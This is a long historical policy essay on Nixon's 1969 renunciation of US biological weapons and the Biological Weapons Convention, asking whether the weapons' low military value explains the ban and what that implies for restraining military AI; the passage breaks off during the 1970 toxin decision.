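# Did biological weapons get banned because they were of little military use, and what does that mean for AI?

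## What was given up, and what is the argument about military value?

A biological weapon is a living organism, such as a bacterium or a virus, spread on purpose to harm people, animals or crops, together with the means of spreading it. The United States began to develop such weapons during the Second World War, and President Richard Nixon gave them up in November 1969. In 1972 governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*, 189 states now belong to the treaty, which was the first multilateral agreement to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

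One explanation for this success is that germ weapons had little military value, meaning that they added little to a state's ability to fight, deter or retaliate, given its other weapons. American planners thought germs slow and unreliable, and the country had nuclear arms, so it lost little by giving germs up. This matters for artificial intelligence because people who want governments to restrain AI look to the convention for lessons. If states gave up only what they did not want, the convention is a weak precedent for AI, which they want very much.

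### Biological, toxin and chemical weapons

A biological weapon needs a means of delivery as well as an organism. According to UNODA's *Biological weapons*, past programmes built missiles, bombs, hand grenades and spray tanks for aircraft, trucks and boats, and some developed small devices for assassination and sabotage.

A chemical weapon is a non-living poison used to kill or disable. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), lists chlorine, which makes the lungs fill with fluid; mustard, which blisters the skin and airways; and nerve agents such as sarin and VX, which overstimulate the muscles until breathing fails.

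*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) sets out the practical differences between biological and chemical weapons. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group wrote it as the main report of a government review that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had commissioned in May through National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). Germs take time to make anyone ill, so they are of little help to a commander who wants quick results on the battlefield. A small amount can infect people across hundreds of square miles, but attackers cannot easily confine the effects to a target, and some diseases can spread beyond the people first infected. Most chemical agents work fast, which suits them to battle, but an army has to deliver far more of them.

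Toxins fall between chemical and biological weapons. They are poisons that living organisms make. The bacterium that causes botulism makes one, and the castor bean makes another, ricin. Toxins are not alive, and they cannot multiply or pass from one victim to the next. The OPCW now treats toxin weapons as both chemical and biological, but in 1969 officials disputed which rules should apply to them.

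### What the United States held in 1969

The American arsenal contained nine agents. Officials classified the ones for use against people as either lethal or incapacitating (meant to disable people temporarily).

| Type | Agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal germs | Anthrax | Severe infection, usually fatal without treatment when inhaled |
| | Tularemia | Fever and pneumonia |
| Incapacitating germs | Brucellosis | Long, recurring fever |
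| | Q fever | Illness resembling severe influenza |
| | Venezuelan equine encephalitis | Fever, sometimes inflammation of the brain |
| Crop diseases | Wheat stem rust | Destroys wheat |
| | Rice blast | Destroys rice |
| Toxins | Botulinum toxin | Paralysis, often fatal |
| | Staphylococcal enterotoxin | Vomiting and fever |

The American biological stockpile was modest. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified papers, lists 220 pounds of anthrax, 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of enterotoxin. Germs also decay in storage. Staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, noted that replacing wheat rust alone took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000. For delivery from the air, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group counted eight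 aircraft spray devices and no working missile. The whole biological programme cost $36.4 million a year, about a fifth of the $172 million the government proposed to spend on chemical warfare. The government held roughly 30,000 tons of chemical agent.

Weight is a poor measure of what Nixon gave up, since a small amount of anthrax can kill many people. The number of spray devices is a better measure. The United States had eight in 1969, too few to mount a large germ attack at short notice. But it could have built up to one, because the army ran a pilot production plant and had approved a germ warhead for its Sergeant missile, though it had not produced many. According to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, Nixon ended the work just when it had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years. So Nixon gave up a small stock and the option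 of a much larger one, though whether that was a real sacrifice depends on how much anyone wanted the option.

### From the British draft to a treaty in force

The diplomacy took nearly six years. Most of these dates come from the official history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*.

- 10 July 1969: Britain submits a draft treaty against biological weapons alone to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva.
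- 19 September 1969: the Soviet Union and its allies propose a rival draft that covers chemical weapons too.
- 25 November 1969: Nixon renounces biological weapons and supports the principles of the British draft.
- 14 February 1970: the White House extends the renunciation to toxins.
- 30 March 1971: the Soviet Union and its allies drop their insistence on including chemical weapons.
- 5 August 1971: the United States and the Soviet Union submit identical texts.
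- 10 April 1972: the convention opens for signature in Washington, London and Moscow.
- 26 March 1975: the convention enters into force, three months after the US Senate approved it unanimously.

Nixon's renunciation applied only to the United States and did not depend on what other states did. His written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, ruled out lethal germs "and all other methods of biological warfare" and confined research to defence. This excluded even answering a biological attack with biological weapons. For chemical weapons, Nixon promised only that the United States would not use them first, so it kept the right to hold them and to retaliate with them. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the classified order in which Kissinger passed these decisions to the departments, also required a yearly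 review of the remaining biological research.

Under Article I of the convention, a member undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, or equipment for delivering them in war. The convention has no list of forbidden germs, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but the same culture becomes illegal if the purpose changes. The treaty set up no inspectorate for verification, which means checking that members comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council.

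### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument from military value runs like this:

1. American planners judged germ weapons to be of little military value.
2. That judgment made it cheap for the United States to renounce them.
3. The renunciation opened the way to a worldwide treaty.
4. Governments judge frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to be of high and growing military value.
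5. The case of biological weapons therefore gives little reason to expect governments to restrain AI.

The first premise is about judged value, meaning the value that decision-makers believed a weapon had. Even if they were wrong about germs, that would not weaken the argument, because people act on what they believe. In October 1969 the National Security Council staff wrote that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility", which is direct evidence of that belief.

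It is harder to show that this belief motivated the president. Nixon (1969) gave a different reason publicly in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, saying that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The two reasons are difficult to separate because a weapon that nobody can control is both a danger to humanity and a bad weapon.

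Nixon's decision cannot have started the treaty, because Britain had tabled its draft more than four months earlier. But only Canada had declared its support for the draft, as Nixon noted in the same remarks. The United States then added its backing, though the Soviet Union held out for a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons for another sixteen months. This sequence supports little more than the claim that Nixon's decision "opened the way" for the treaty.

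American negotiators used a version of the argument when they defended the British plan to deal with biological weapons alone. They pointed out that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and that many states kept them to deter an attack or answer one. Those states would not disarm without reliable assurance that others had done the same. The Americans said biological weapons posed "less intractable problems". This suggests that low military value could make a ban easier to agree on, because a government that sees little use in a weapon loses little if a rival cheats and can sign without inspectors. It would want proof of disarmament for a weapon it relied on, and such proof is hard to get.

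Within months, critics were attributing the renunciation to the weapons' low military value. In the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1970), the researcher Arthur Kanegis complained that Nixon had given up only the "militarily unreliable part" of the germ arsenal and had kept the useful part, the toxins, by relabelling them as chemicals. The same issue reprinted a news report that Nixon had just banned toxins as well, so the complaint about toxins was already out of date.

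People now apply the same reasoning to AI. In online discussions of autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision, some participants doubt that the ban on germs is a useful model. They argue that scientists in the 1960s could persuade Congress and the public that germs made poor weapons, but that it will be harder to make that case about machines that engineers can keep improving and that cannot start an epidemic. Disease also frightens people in a way that a clever machine may not. One person replies that germs were clearly less useful, but that chemical weapons are a closer parallel because states eventually banned them even though they had military defenders. Others who draw lessons from the convention for AI treaties add that Washington could worry less about verification because it thought biological weapons useless and had already renounced them.

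Cross and Carus, two specialists in the history of germ warfare programmes, made the general claim most explicitly in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (October 2025). They argue that states gladly give up weapons that seem useless or only marginally useful, especially when signing a treaty brings diplomatic credit. They accept that biological weapons carry an unusual stigma, but think low utility "almost certainly outweighs" it as the reason so few states have them. They do not extend the claim to restraint over AI.

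Their main evidence is that states have hardly ever used biological weapons in war. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale case they recognise. Most programmes employed fewer than a hundred people and never produced an effective weapon. But rare use is weaker evidence of low military value than it looks. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and few people conclude that nuclear weapons are useless. Cross and Carus also report that the number of offensive biological programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the convention took effect, so several governments evidently still thought the weapons could be useful.

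### What "enabler" could mean

The claim that low military value enabled the ban can mean three different things, and only some of them have implications for AI. Here, L stands for a judgment that a weapon has low military value, and R for renouncing the weapon.

If low military value is a sufficient cause, states give up any weapon that planners judge to be of little value, so P(R | L) = 1. Even if this were true, it would imply nothing about AI, because it doesn't cover weapons of high value. A weapon that its owners rated poorly but kept would be evidence against it. The American programme may be an example. The Defense Department had cut its research budget from $39 million in fiscal 1964 to $30 million without closing it, and if those cuts reflected doubts about the weapons, then doubts alone were not enough to end the programme. The Soviet Union, which signed the convention and secretly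 kept a vast programme, is not a clear counterexample, since it may have rated biological weapons more highly.

Thinking a weapon has little military value may be a necessary condition for giving it up, which would mean P(R | not L) = 0, where R is giving up the weapon and L is thinking it has little value. If this were true, the pessimistic conclusion about AI would be secure, but the events of 1969 cannot establish it. At most, they could show that Nixon would not have given up biological weapons if his planners had valued them more. A rule about all weapons needs evidence from other weapons, and a single weapon that its owners valued and still gave up would refute it. Chemical weapons are the obvious candidate. Nixon kept them in 1969 because officials saw a use for them in retaliation, and a later convention banned them. But it is hard to establish whether governments still valued them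 when they agreed to that ban.

Low military value may have made restraint more likely but not been necessary for it. AI's military value would then count against restraint without ruling it out. How strongly would depend on how much low value raises the odds of restraint, and on what other pressures are present. The evidence for this reading is that other pressures also moved officials, including public criticism. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a study of the chemical and biological programmes because he expected criticism of them to grow. The planners' low opinion of germ weapons may still explain what the study recommended.

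## What did American planners conclude in 1969?

American planners concluded that germ weapons added almost nothing to the nuclear and chemical arms the country already had. The civilian agencies were close to agreeing on this by late October 1969. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, disagreed until a meeting with Nixon on 18 November, when their chairman largely conceded. Their case was stronger than that outcome suggests, and the officials who ran the review did not consider all of it.

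### Who took part and what they had to decide

Kissinger sent the order for the study, *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969), to the secretaries of state and defense, the director of central intelligence, the president's science adviser and the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He assigned the work to a committee from these agencies, the Political-Military Group, with a report due by 5 September. Ronald Spiers of the State Department chaired the committee. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, received only a copy of the order, although his officers later took part in the discussions.

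The order was broad. According to Wampler, it covered the threat from other countries, the usefulness of the weapons, testing, stockpiles and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty against using chemical and germ weapons in war that the United States had never ratified. By October officials had reduced the biological part to four choices:

- keep both lethal and incapacitating germ weapons;
- keep only the incapacitating ones;
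- keep no weapons, but continue research for both attack and defence;
- continue research for defence only.

The choice depended on whether germ weapons could help deter or answer an attack in any way that nuclear weapons could not. On 30 October, Kissinger chaired a meeting of the review group that prepared the matter for the president. According to the minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), he asked why the country would need germ weapons if it used nuclear ones.

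In a study completed in the summer of 1969, the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended that the United States renounce all offensive germ warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy its stocks and hold none in future. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, endorsed the recommendations and sent them to Kissinger on 22 October. Kissinger had also heard from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague. According to Wampler, Meselson's studies described the weapons as high-risk and of limited use.

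### The case against germ weapons

In a summary for the meeting of 30 October 1969, the staff of the National Security Council classed lethal biological agents as weapons for killing whole populations, which made them of little help in winning a battle. The staff concluded that they had "no clearly defined military utility" because they could not be relied on or controlled, would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and would act too slowly in retaliation.

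A commander could not know in advance how many people a germ attack would disable. Vincent McRae, who represented the White House science office in the review group, said that people's reactions to the germs were uncertain. He thought the armed forces would choose germ weapons only in rare circumstances. He said the government had little data on how well they would work, even for a small operation such as an attack on an island.

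Control meant confining the germs to their target. Kissinger asked Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs, whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic in Western Europe would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy answered only that the population could be prepared.

Officials disagreed more than the staff summary suggests about whether biological weapons could be controlled. Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014) reprints part of the committee's final report of 10 November, where uncertain control is the first argument against keeping lethal germs. According to a footnote, tests had shown that control was possible in anything short of a strategic attack if the attacker left large safety zones. The objection was therefore strongest against the use that the staff thought most likely, an attack on a whole population.

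The arsenal was also weakening while officials debated its future, because germs decay in storage and the government had paused replacing spoiled stocks until the review was over.

The staff argued that biological weapons would be redundant in a full nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union, because missiles and bombers would already have destroyed the cities that germs might infect. They applied much the same reasoning to crop diseases, which they saw as one more way of attacking a whole population, by starving it and ruining its economy.

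Nuclear weapons did not make incapacitating germs redundant, because nobody would use a nuclear weapon just to make an enemy temporarily ill. Vannoy described how the germs might work on an island, where the defenders would develop a high fever within two to four days that would last a week or ten days. The committee's report added that such weapons might help prepare a landing from the sea, disrupt an enemy's rear areas or capture a place with fewer deaths than conventional weapons would cause.

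The staff replied that the United States could not use incapacitating germs to deter an attack or usefully respond to one. They saw an advantage only if the United States struck first, against an unprepared country that had no means of escalating. Most governments would see such a strike as illegal, and an enemy under attack might mistake a disabling germ for a lethal one. Vannoy accepted that the weapons would probably kill some children, old people and sick people. Kissinger later told Nixon that the American agents were "lethal to anyone without two nurses".

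The planners still accepted that germ weapons could kill. Vannoy said that they would be highly effective against civilians, and Kissinger did not dispute it. Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency said that American experiments suggested they would be very effective in any air-conditioned building. The whole group agreed that a country could acquire germ weapons before it could acquire nuclear ones. But the planners thought germ weapons added little to an American arsenal that already held thousands of nuclear warheads. A government without such an arsenal could reasonably have reached a different conclusion from the same facts.

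### What retaliation would have looked like

Retaliation in kind means answering an attack with the same type of weapon. Kissinger summed up the trouble with it on 30 October: it takes time to detect a germ attack, time to deliver a counterattack and time for the counterattack to work. DuBridge gave rough figures at the meeting with Nixon, in minutes that Mauroni reprints. He spoke of perhaps two weeks of incubation, followed by two weeks to retaliate. On those figures, and with American germ weapons loaded and ready, the sequence would run as follows:

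- **Day 0:** The enemy spreads the germs. Nobody notices.
- **About day 14:** People fall ill. Doctors have to recognise the outbreak as an attack, and intelligence officers have to find out who made it.
- **Day 14 at the earliest:** American aircraft spray the enemy.
- **About day 28:** The enemy's people begin to fall ill.

Vannoy told the review group that the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal germs, so a large retaliatory attack would have had to wait for new production. Wheeler said that the plant at Pine Bluff, in Arkansas, needed 30 days to start up. The enemy's first illnesses would then have come at about day 58, even if the plant had filled every order on its first day of production.

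A nuclear reply ordered on day 14 would land the same day. Nerve gas also acts very quickly, and the United States kept some in Germany for use in Europe. The committee estimated that without those stocks, a first chemical reply would take at least another 14 days to arrive. So gas shipped from America would have taken effect no sooner than the best-case germ attack.

The first two weeks on this timeline would delay any kind of reply, because nobody can answer an attack before noticing it. That delay is a reason to build better detectors but has little bearing on which weapon to hold. The two weeks after the counterattack are the delay specific to germs, and the enemy can go on fighting during them. The staff doubted that the reply would achieve much even then, since a government that plans a germ attack has had plenty of time to protect its own people. They also judged that armies could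 defend themselves against germs more easily than against gas.

The delay before germs take effect matters less for deterrence, because an enemy who expects an epidemic in four weeks still has a reason not to attack. The case against germs as a deterrent is therefore mainly that nuclear weapons make them redundant, which assumes that an enemy would believe in a nuclear reply. Wheeler told Nixon that the United States would have to meet a germ attack with massive conventional force or with nuclear weapons, and that a nuclear reply risked escalation. DuBridge answered that chemical weapons would be a better choice than nuclear ones. As long as the United States kept its gas, it had an option between conventional and nuclear war without needing germs.

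### The Joint Chiefs' case for keeping them

Wheeler's main argument was that the weapons were cheap insurance. About 80 percent of the biological budget went to research, development and testing, and only $7 million a year to agents and delivery systems. Every agency wanted to continue some research, so renouncing the weapons would save only part of the budget, and the direct cost of keeping them was close to that $7 million.

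Pine Bluff could go into production in 30 days, but Wheeler said that a closed plant would take two to three years to reactivate. The committee listed this among the arguments for keeping lethal germs, because the United States could not rebuild its capability within any likely period of warning. Richard Pedersen of the State Department asked whether ordinary drug factories could make the germs instead. Vannoy first said that they could not, because of the controls and packaging that germ weapons need. He then conceded that adapted factories might shorten the delay in wartime, though he thought that developing a delivery system would be as hard as producing the germs.

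The Joint Chiefs also thought the weapons helped deter a Soviet germ attack, and Wheeler called this their major value. But he said the stocks amounted to pounds, not tons, and allowed only modest retaliation. That made the deterrent hard to believe, and the staff thought a full capability would require a larger programme. The Chiefs were defending a force that their own spokesmen described as inadequate, which weakened the claim that it was cheap insurance.

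Their argument about verification was stronger. Vannoy said that without site inspections, the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether another country was producing germ weapons, and Edward Proctor of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) agreed. Proctor had information about chemical exercises in the Soviet Union and its allies but none about biological ones. Loomis pointed out that this lack of information proved little, because the best use of germs would be secret and would not need exercises. Kissinger said that a Czech chemist had told him of a major effort, but that he did not know whether it involved gas or germs.

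Officials drew opposite lessons from this ignorance. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep germ weapons because the Soviet Union might have them. The staff called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable" and concluded that American germ weapons would not help against it. The United States could not retaliate against an attacker it could not identify. The staff's argument was stronger on secret attacks. Against an open Soviet attack, germ weapons would help only if they were the best available reply, and the Chiefs had trouble describing a case in which they were.

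Vannoy said that if the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on strict limits to nuclear arms, the United States might face a strong Soviet germ capability that it could not match. This was the best objection to the argument that germ weapons were redundant, because they are redundant only while other weapons can do their job. It was also timely, since American and Soviet negotiators opened talks on limiting nuclear arms that November, although those talks were not about giving the weapons up. Vannoy said that the Joint Chiefs' staff would recommend that Wheeler raise the point with Nixon. The minutes of the 18 November meeting do not show Wheeler doing so.

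### How Laird and Kissinger shaped the verdict

Laird, the secretary of defense, was in charge of germ weapons and was their strongest opponent in the Cabinet. He had formed a view before the review finished. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official list of the review's papers, he told his staff that summer to stop using a single term for the two programmes. He said one was for chemical warfare and the other was for biological research. The army was still holding anthrax for use in war at the time.

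Laird also slowed the review. Spiers told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Political-Military Affairs (Spiers)* that the Defense Department, at Laird's request, had asked for another month to work out its position. Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. Historians describe two Pentagon papers on germ weapons that reached opposite conclusions. Laird withdrew the one that favoured the weapons, and the Army staff, whose service ran the programme, had little say in the department's final position.

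The official list complicates this account a little. In August Laird told a subordinate that the department's paper should include the views of all the interested offices, and that he wanted to be consulted during the drafting. He may have meant both instructions sincerely. The Joint Chiefs were still heard, and Vannoy argued for them at length on 30 October, but they were dissenting from their own department. Because the secretary of defense wanted to give up the weapons, no other agency had to overrule the Pentagon. On 17 November Spiers advised William Rogers, the secretary of state, to support Laird's position.

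Kissinger's staff also expected a particular result. Before the October meeting, they told him in *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that there seemed to be general agreement on limiting research to defence, though the Joint Chiefs might disagree. Their summary of the same date said that all other agencies shared the Defense Department's position, and someone added "except JCS" by hand.

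The same talking points show that the staff did not yet expect to lose the option completely. They wrote that with a research base, and with the existing production plant at Pine Bluff kept in readiness, the country could quickly begin making germs for attack. This made renunciation look like a smaller loss than it would be if the plant closed, and closing it would also leave the Chiefs' complaint about rebuilding time unanswered. The staff left the plant's future for a later decision.

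The range of arguments narrowed again when Kissinger wrote to Nixon on 17 November. A week earlier the committee had listed three reasons for continuing research into attack as well as defence. Such research would provide knowledge useful for defence, shorten the time needed to respond to a new threat, and reduce the risk of technological surprise, meaning a new enemy weapon for which the United States had no answer. The committee had also warned that research for defence alone would increase that risk.

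Kissinger kept offensive research on his list of options, as a middle position between keeping germ weapons and giving them up, but gave Nixon no argument for it. He set out the reasons for keeping the weapons and the reasons for having only a research programme. He listed protection against technological surprise as an advantage of research but did not pass on the committee's warning. His recommendation partly made up for this omission, since it allowed enough offensive research to guard against surprise.

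A fuller paper would probably not have reversed the verdict. The science advisers reached the same conclusion separately, and the Joint Chiefs had ample opportunity in October to describe a war in which the weapons would matter. But the way the review was handled makes the agreement among agencies weaker evidence than it appears. Several of them were following Laird, so their support can't be counted as independent military judgments.

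### The meeting of 18 November 1969

Nixon met the National Security Council that afternoon. He called chemical and biological warfare a difficult and unpleasant subject about which "we have little real knowledge". Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, then gave a briefing. In his prepared notes, he described American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions as very limited.

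Wheeler said the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the present stockpile and the option to produce more, because the cost was low, being unable to respond would be a catastrophe, and enemy programmes were hard to verify. DuBridge questioned whether germs had much value for retaliation, given the delays, the uncertainty about how they would spread and the possibility of epidemics.

Wheeler, who had argued for the stockpile only minutes before, then retreated. He said the Joint Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones and would like to see a minimal research programme directed at defence. That was very close to the option the other agencies supported.

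The minutes don't record why Wheeler changed his position, but Laird's remarks suggest a reason. Laird told the meeting that grouping chemical and biological weapons together was a "bad trap", because people who opposed biological warfare then opposed chemical warfare too, and the country needed chemical weapons for deterrence. Biological weapons, he said, had no deterrent quality. An officer who cared most about keeping chemical weapons therefore had good reason to give up biological ones. If Wheeler reasoned this way, his retreat is good evidence that the Joint Chiefs ranked biological weapons well below chemical weapons, but weaker evidence that they thought biological weapons were worthless.

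Nobody else defended the weapons. Rogers said there was not much disagreement, and the discussion moved on to tear gas, the Geneva Protocol and how to announce the decision. Nixon's order of 25 November still permitted research into the offensive aspects of germs where officials needed it to decide on defences. Vannoy had argued in October that nobody could test a defence without a weapon to test it against, and this was the only part of the Joint Chiefs' position that the order kept.

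## Was low military value what decided the matter?

Low military value explains which weapons Nixon gave up better than it explains why he gave up any in 1969. Biological weapons had been slow and hard to control since the United States began working on them, yet earlier presidents had kept the programme going. In 1969 the government came under pressure to defend its chemical and biological weapons in public. It could respond by giving up the biological ones because its planners thought they had so little military value.

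### Why the question came up in 1969

The drawbacks the planners listed were not new, and the United States had held hydrogen bombs since the 1950s. If low military value were enough to end a programme, the biological weapons programme should have ended years earlier.

Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later advised Kissinger, had tried to end the US biological weapons programme in 1963, as a summer consultant to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He said in an interview in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he wrote papers against germ weapons and that the agency's director raised the subject with the White House. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied that his staff were too busy. In 1966 Meselson organised a petition on chemical and biological weapons, which thousands of scientists signed, but President Lyndon Johnson made no public reply.

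Few officers wanted the weapons even then. Meselson recalled that the germ laboratory at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, had great trouble getting any of the armed services to buy one. Commanders needed to know how many aircraft an attack would take, which nobody could calculate without knowing the dose that infects a person. Army researchers established the dose for tularemia by infecting volunteers and then curing them with antibiotics. As far as Meselson knew, the Air Force still did not buy the tularemia weapon.

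The programme survived this lack of interest because nobody with the power to end it had to think about it. In October 1969 National Security Council staff wrote that the country had no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical and biological warfare. Low military value was a long-standing condition, so it can't explain why the programme ended when it did. It may still have settled the outcome once somebody asked whether to keep the programme, but something else had to raise that question.

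An accident helped make chemical and biological weapons a political issue. In March 1968 the Army tested nerve gas at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and about 3,000 sheep died nearby. The Army was slow to admit the test, and it later paid the owner without accepting responsibility. In February 1969 NBC broadcast a documentary about the sheep and about the Army's practice of sinking old weapons at sea. Richard McCarthy, a congressman, watched it with his wife, and when she asked what he knew about the subject, he had to say he knew nothing. On 30 April the biologist Matthew Meselson testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The same day, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for a study of US policy on these weapons.

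In July, six weeks after Kissinger ordered the study, a chemical bomb leaked at an American base on Okinawa. The Japanese government had not known that the United States kept such weapons there. The leak added to the pressure on the people conducting the study, which was already under way.

In his history of the germ programme, Ed Regis suggests that the controversy over the sheep helped to drive Nixon's decision. Jonathan Tucker, a weapons specialist who reviewed the book in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that a chemical agent killed the sheep. The bomb on Okinawa was a chemical weapon too. Public alarm over these accidents can therefore explain why the government reviewed its policy, but not why Nixon gave up germs and kept nerve gas.

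Explaining the decision by pressure from Congress has the same problem. Senator Thomas McIntyre proposed an amendment to require reports to Congress twice a year and restrict how the military stored and disposed of both kinds of weapon. Laird supported it. According to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), Congress's restrictions became law on 19 November 1969, the day after Nixon met the National Security Council. But Congress had asked for oversight and safety, and Nixon could have obeyed the law while keeping every weapon.

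Criticism over Vietnam also focused more on chemicals than on germs. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides there, and Tucker thinks Nixon may have renounced germ weapons to deflect that criticism. Wampler likewise describes an administration that felt an urgent need to answer critics stirred up by the war. There is good evidence that Nixon wanted political credit. He told the council that "the public relations aspect is very important", and the day after the announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved as much. Giving up germ weapons was also convenient because it took nothing away from the forces in Vietnam. But it did not silence the critics, and in December DuBridge, the science adviser, was still urging Kissinger to find a policy that would answer complaints about tear gas and herbicides.

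Scientists supplied the judgment that the weapons had little military value, as well as some of the pressure. Meselson told the Senate committee that germs were too unpredictable to be useful to a country with nuclear weapons, and DuBridge's advisers said much the same in private. But Meselson had been making the case since 1963, so the argument alone had not been enough. By 1969 he also had access to the White House. He and Kissinger were old friends, and when they met by chance at Boston airport soon after Kissinger's appointment, Kissinger asked him what to do about "your thing" and Meselson offered to write some papers.

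### Why germs went and gas stayed

On the day he gave up germ weapons, Nixon kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation, although officials had argued that nuclear arms made both redundant. In a paper that Mauroni reprints, Kissinger told Nixon that some officials thought smaller, battlefield nuclear weapons made lethal gas unnecessary as a deterrent. They also thought that holding gas might encourage a gas attack, because the enemy would expect a milder reply. Kissinger still recommended keeping the gas, including the stocks in Germany.

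Gas survived this argument because its defenders could describe a military use for it. An army under gas attack has to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing. If it answers with gas, the enemy has to wear them too and loses the advantage. Germs worked too slowly to do this, and a nuclear reply risked escalation. Officials also valued gas as something to trade in arms control talks. Kissinger's paper listed this as a reason for keeping gas but not germs, although the United States could have traded either.

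Nixon kept chemical weapons because his advisers believed in them, before anyone had properly examined whether they were right. Kenneth Rush, a senior official, later urged Kissinger to order a study of "the essential unexplored questions", including the rationale for a chemical deterrent. Nixon did limit the weapons by ruling out first use, and the government made no new lethal agent in the period that the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* covers.

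Some officials wanted to give up biological weapons in order to protect chemical ones. Laird had complained about grouping the two together, and the first item of Nixon's order, in the text that Kissinger circulated, replaced the official term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" with two separate names. In December Laird sent other departments a memorandum on why they should keep the two apart. Tucker also thinks Nixon may have wanted to stay free to modernise the chemical arsenal, which mattered more to the Pentagon than the biological one.

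This motive depends on the judgment that germ weapons had little value, because nobody sacrifices the more useful weapon to save the less useful one. But germ weapons also put a weapon Laird wanted at risk, so he had a reason to get rid of them as well as a willingness to let them go. That helps to explain why a defence secretary led the campaign against a weapon in his own arsenal.

The British draft treaty suited Nixon because it left out chemical weapons. It arrived after the review had begun, increased the diplomatic benefit of giving up germ weapons, and put the United States under some pressure to take a position. According to the State Department list of documents, Charles Yost, the American representative at the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled policy. Yet Kissinger told Nixon that no one in the government wanted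 to accept the draft as it stood, and that the United States could support it only if Nixon first limited the germ programme to defence.

Moral revulsion is harder to separate from the other motives. Tucker believes that an old aversion to poison and disease has kept states from using germ weapons, and Nixon may have shared it. Meselson gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and says Kissinger told him that it made a big impression on the president. But this account rests on Meselson's memory of a conversation decades earlier. Nixon kept poison gas, though it disgusted people too. In the papers prepared for him, officials treated revulsion mainly as a matter of public and foreign opinion that the government had to consider.

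Meselson mainly argued that germ weapons could be too useful to other countries. When he visited Fort Detrick in 1963, an officer showed him a building for making anthrax and explained that the spores would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States should want weapons of mass killing to stay so expensive that hardly anyone else could afford them. On this view, the United States gained little from having germ weapons but benefited greatly if other countries didn't have them, which is a stronger reason to renounce them than low military value alone.

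Tucker finds this motive plausible and suggests that Nixon was sending poorer states a misleading message that germs were not worth the effort, although American trials had shown how many people they could kill. If so, Nixon's public statements about the weapons are poor evidence of what he believed. But officials had also called germs unreliable and redundant in secret meetings, where they had no foreign audience to mislead. Kissinger's paper of 17 November did not mention poorer states among its reasons for giving up germs. The motive probably mattered more to Meselson than to Nixon in November, though it came up again when the government turned to toxins.

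### The toxin decision of February 1970

Nixon's announcement left the status of toxins unclear, and the New York Times soon reported that agencies disagreed about whether they were chemical or biological. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a review, in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, to cover the toxins' military usefulness and the effect on America's international position. Michael Guhin, a member of his staff, had advised him to base the size of the programme on the toxins' "relative utility as chemical weapons" and their contribution to national security.

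Officials thought that toxins had little use yet but might have more later. In the January minutes that Mauroni reprints, Kissinger asked what toxins were good for, and Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, said that a small amount could cover a larger area than other chemicals but did not persist. McRae, of the White House science office, called botulinum a poor weapon because armies could immunise their troops against it. Shellfish poison looked more dangerous, but nobody knew how to make it in quantity. Vannoy admitted that the government knew little about toxins and argued that it should keep studying them for that reason, since they might "prove to be the best thing we have". The existing stock was less than 15 pounds of lethal toxin and 100 pounds of incapacitating toxin in bulk.

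The agencies considered three options:

- keep the right to make toxins by any method, which the Joint Chiefs wanted;
- give up toxins made by living organisms but keep the right to use any that chemists could synthesise, which Laird favoured;
- give up all toxins, which the State Department favoured.

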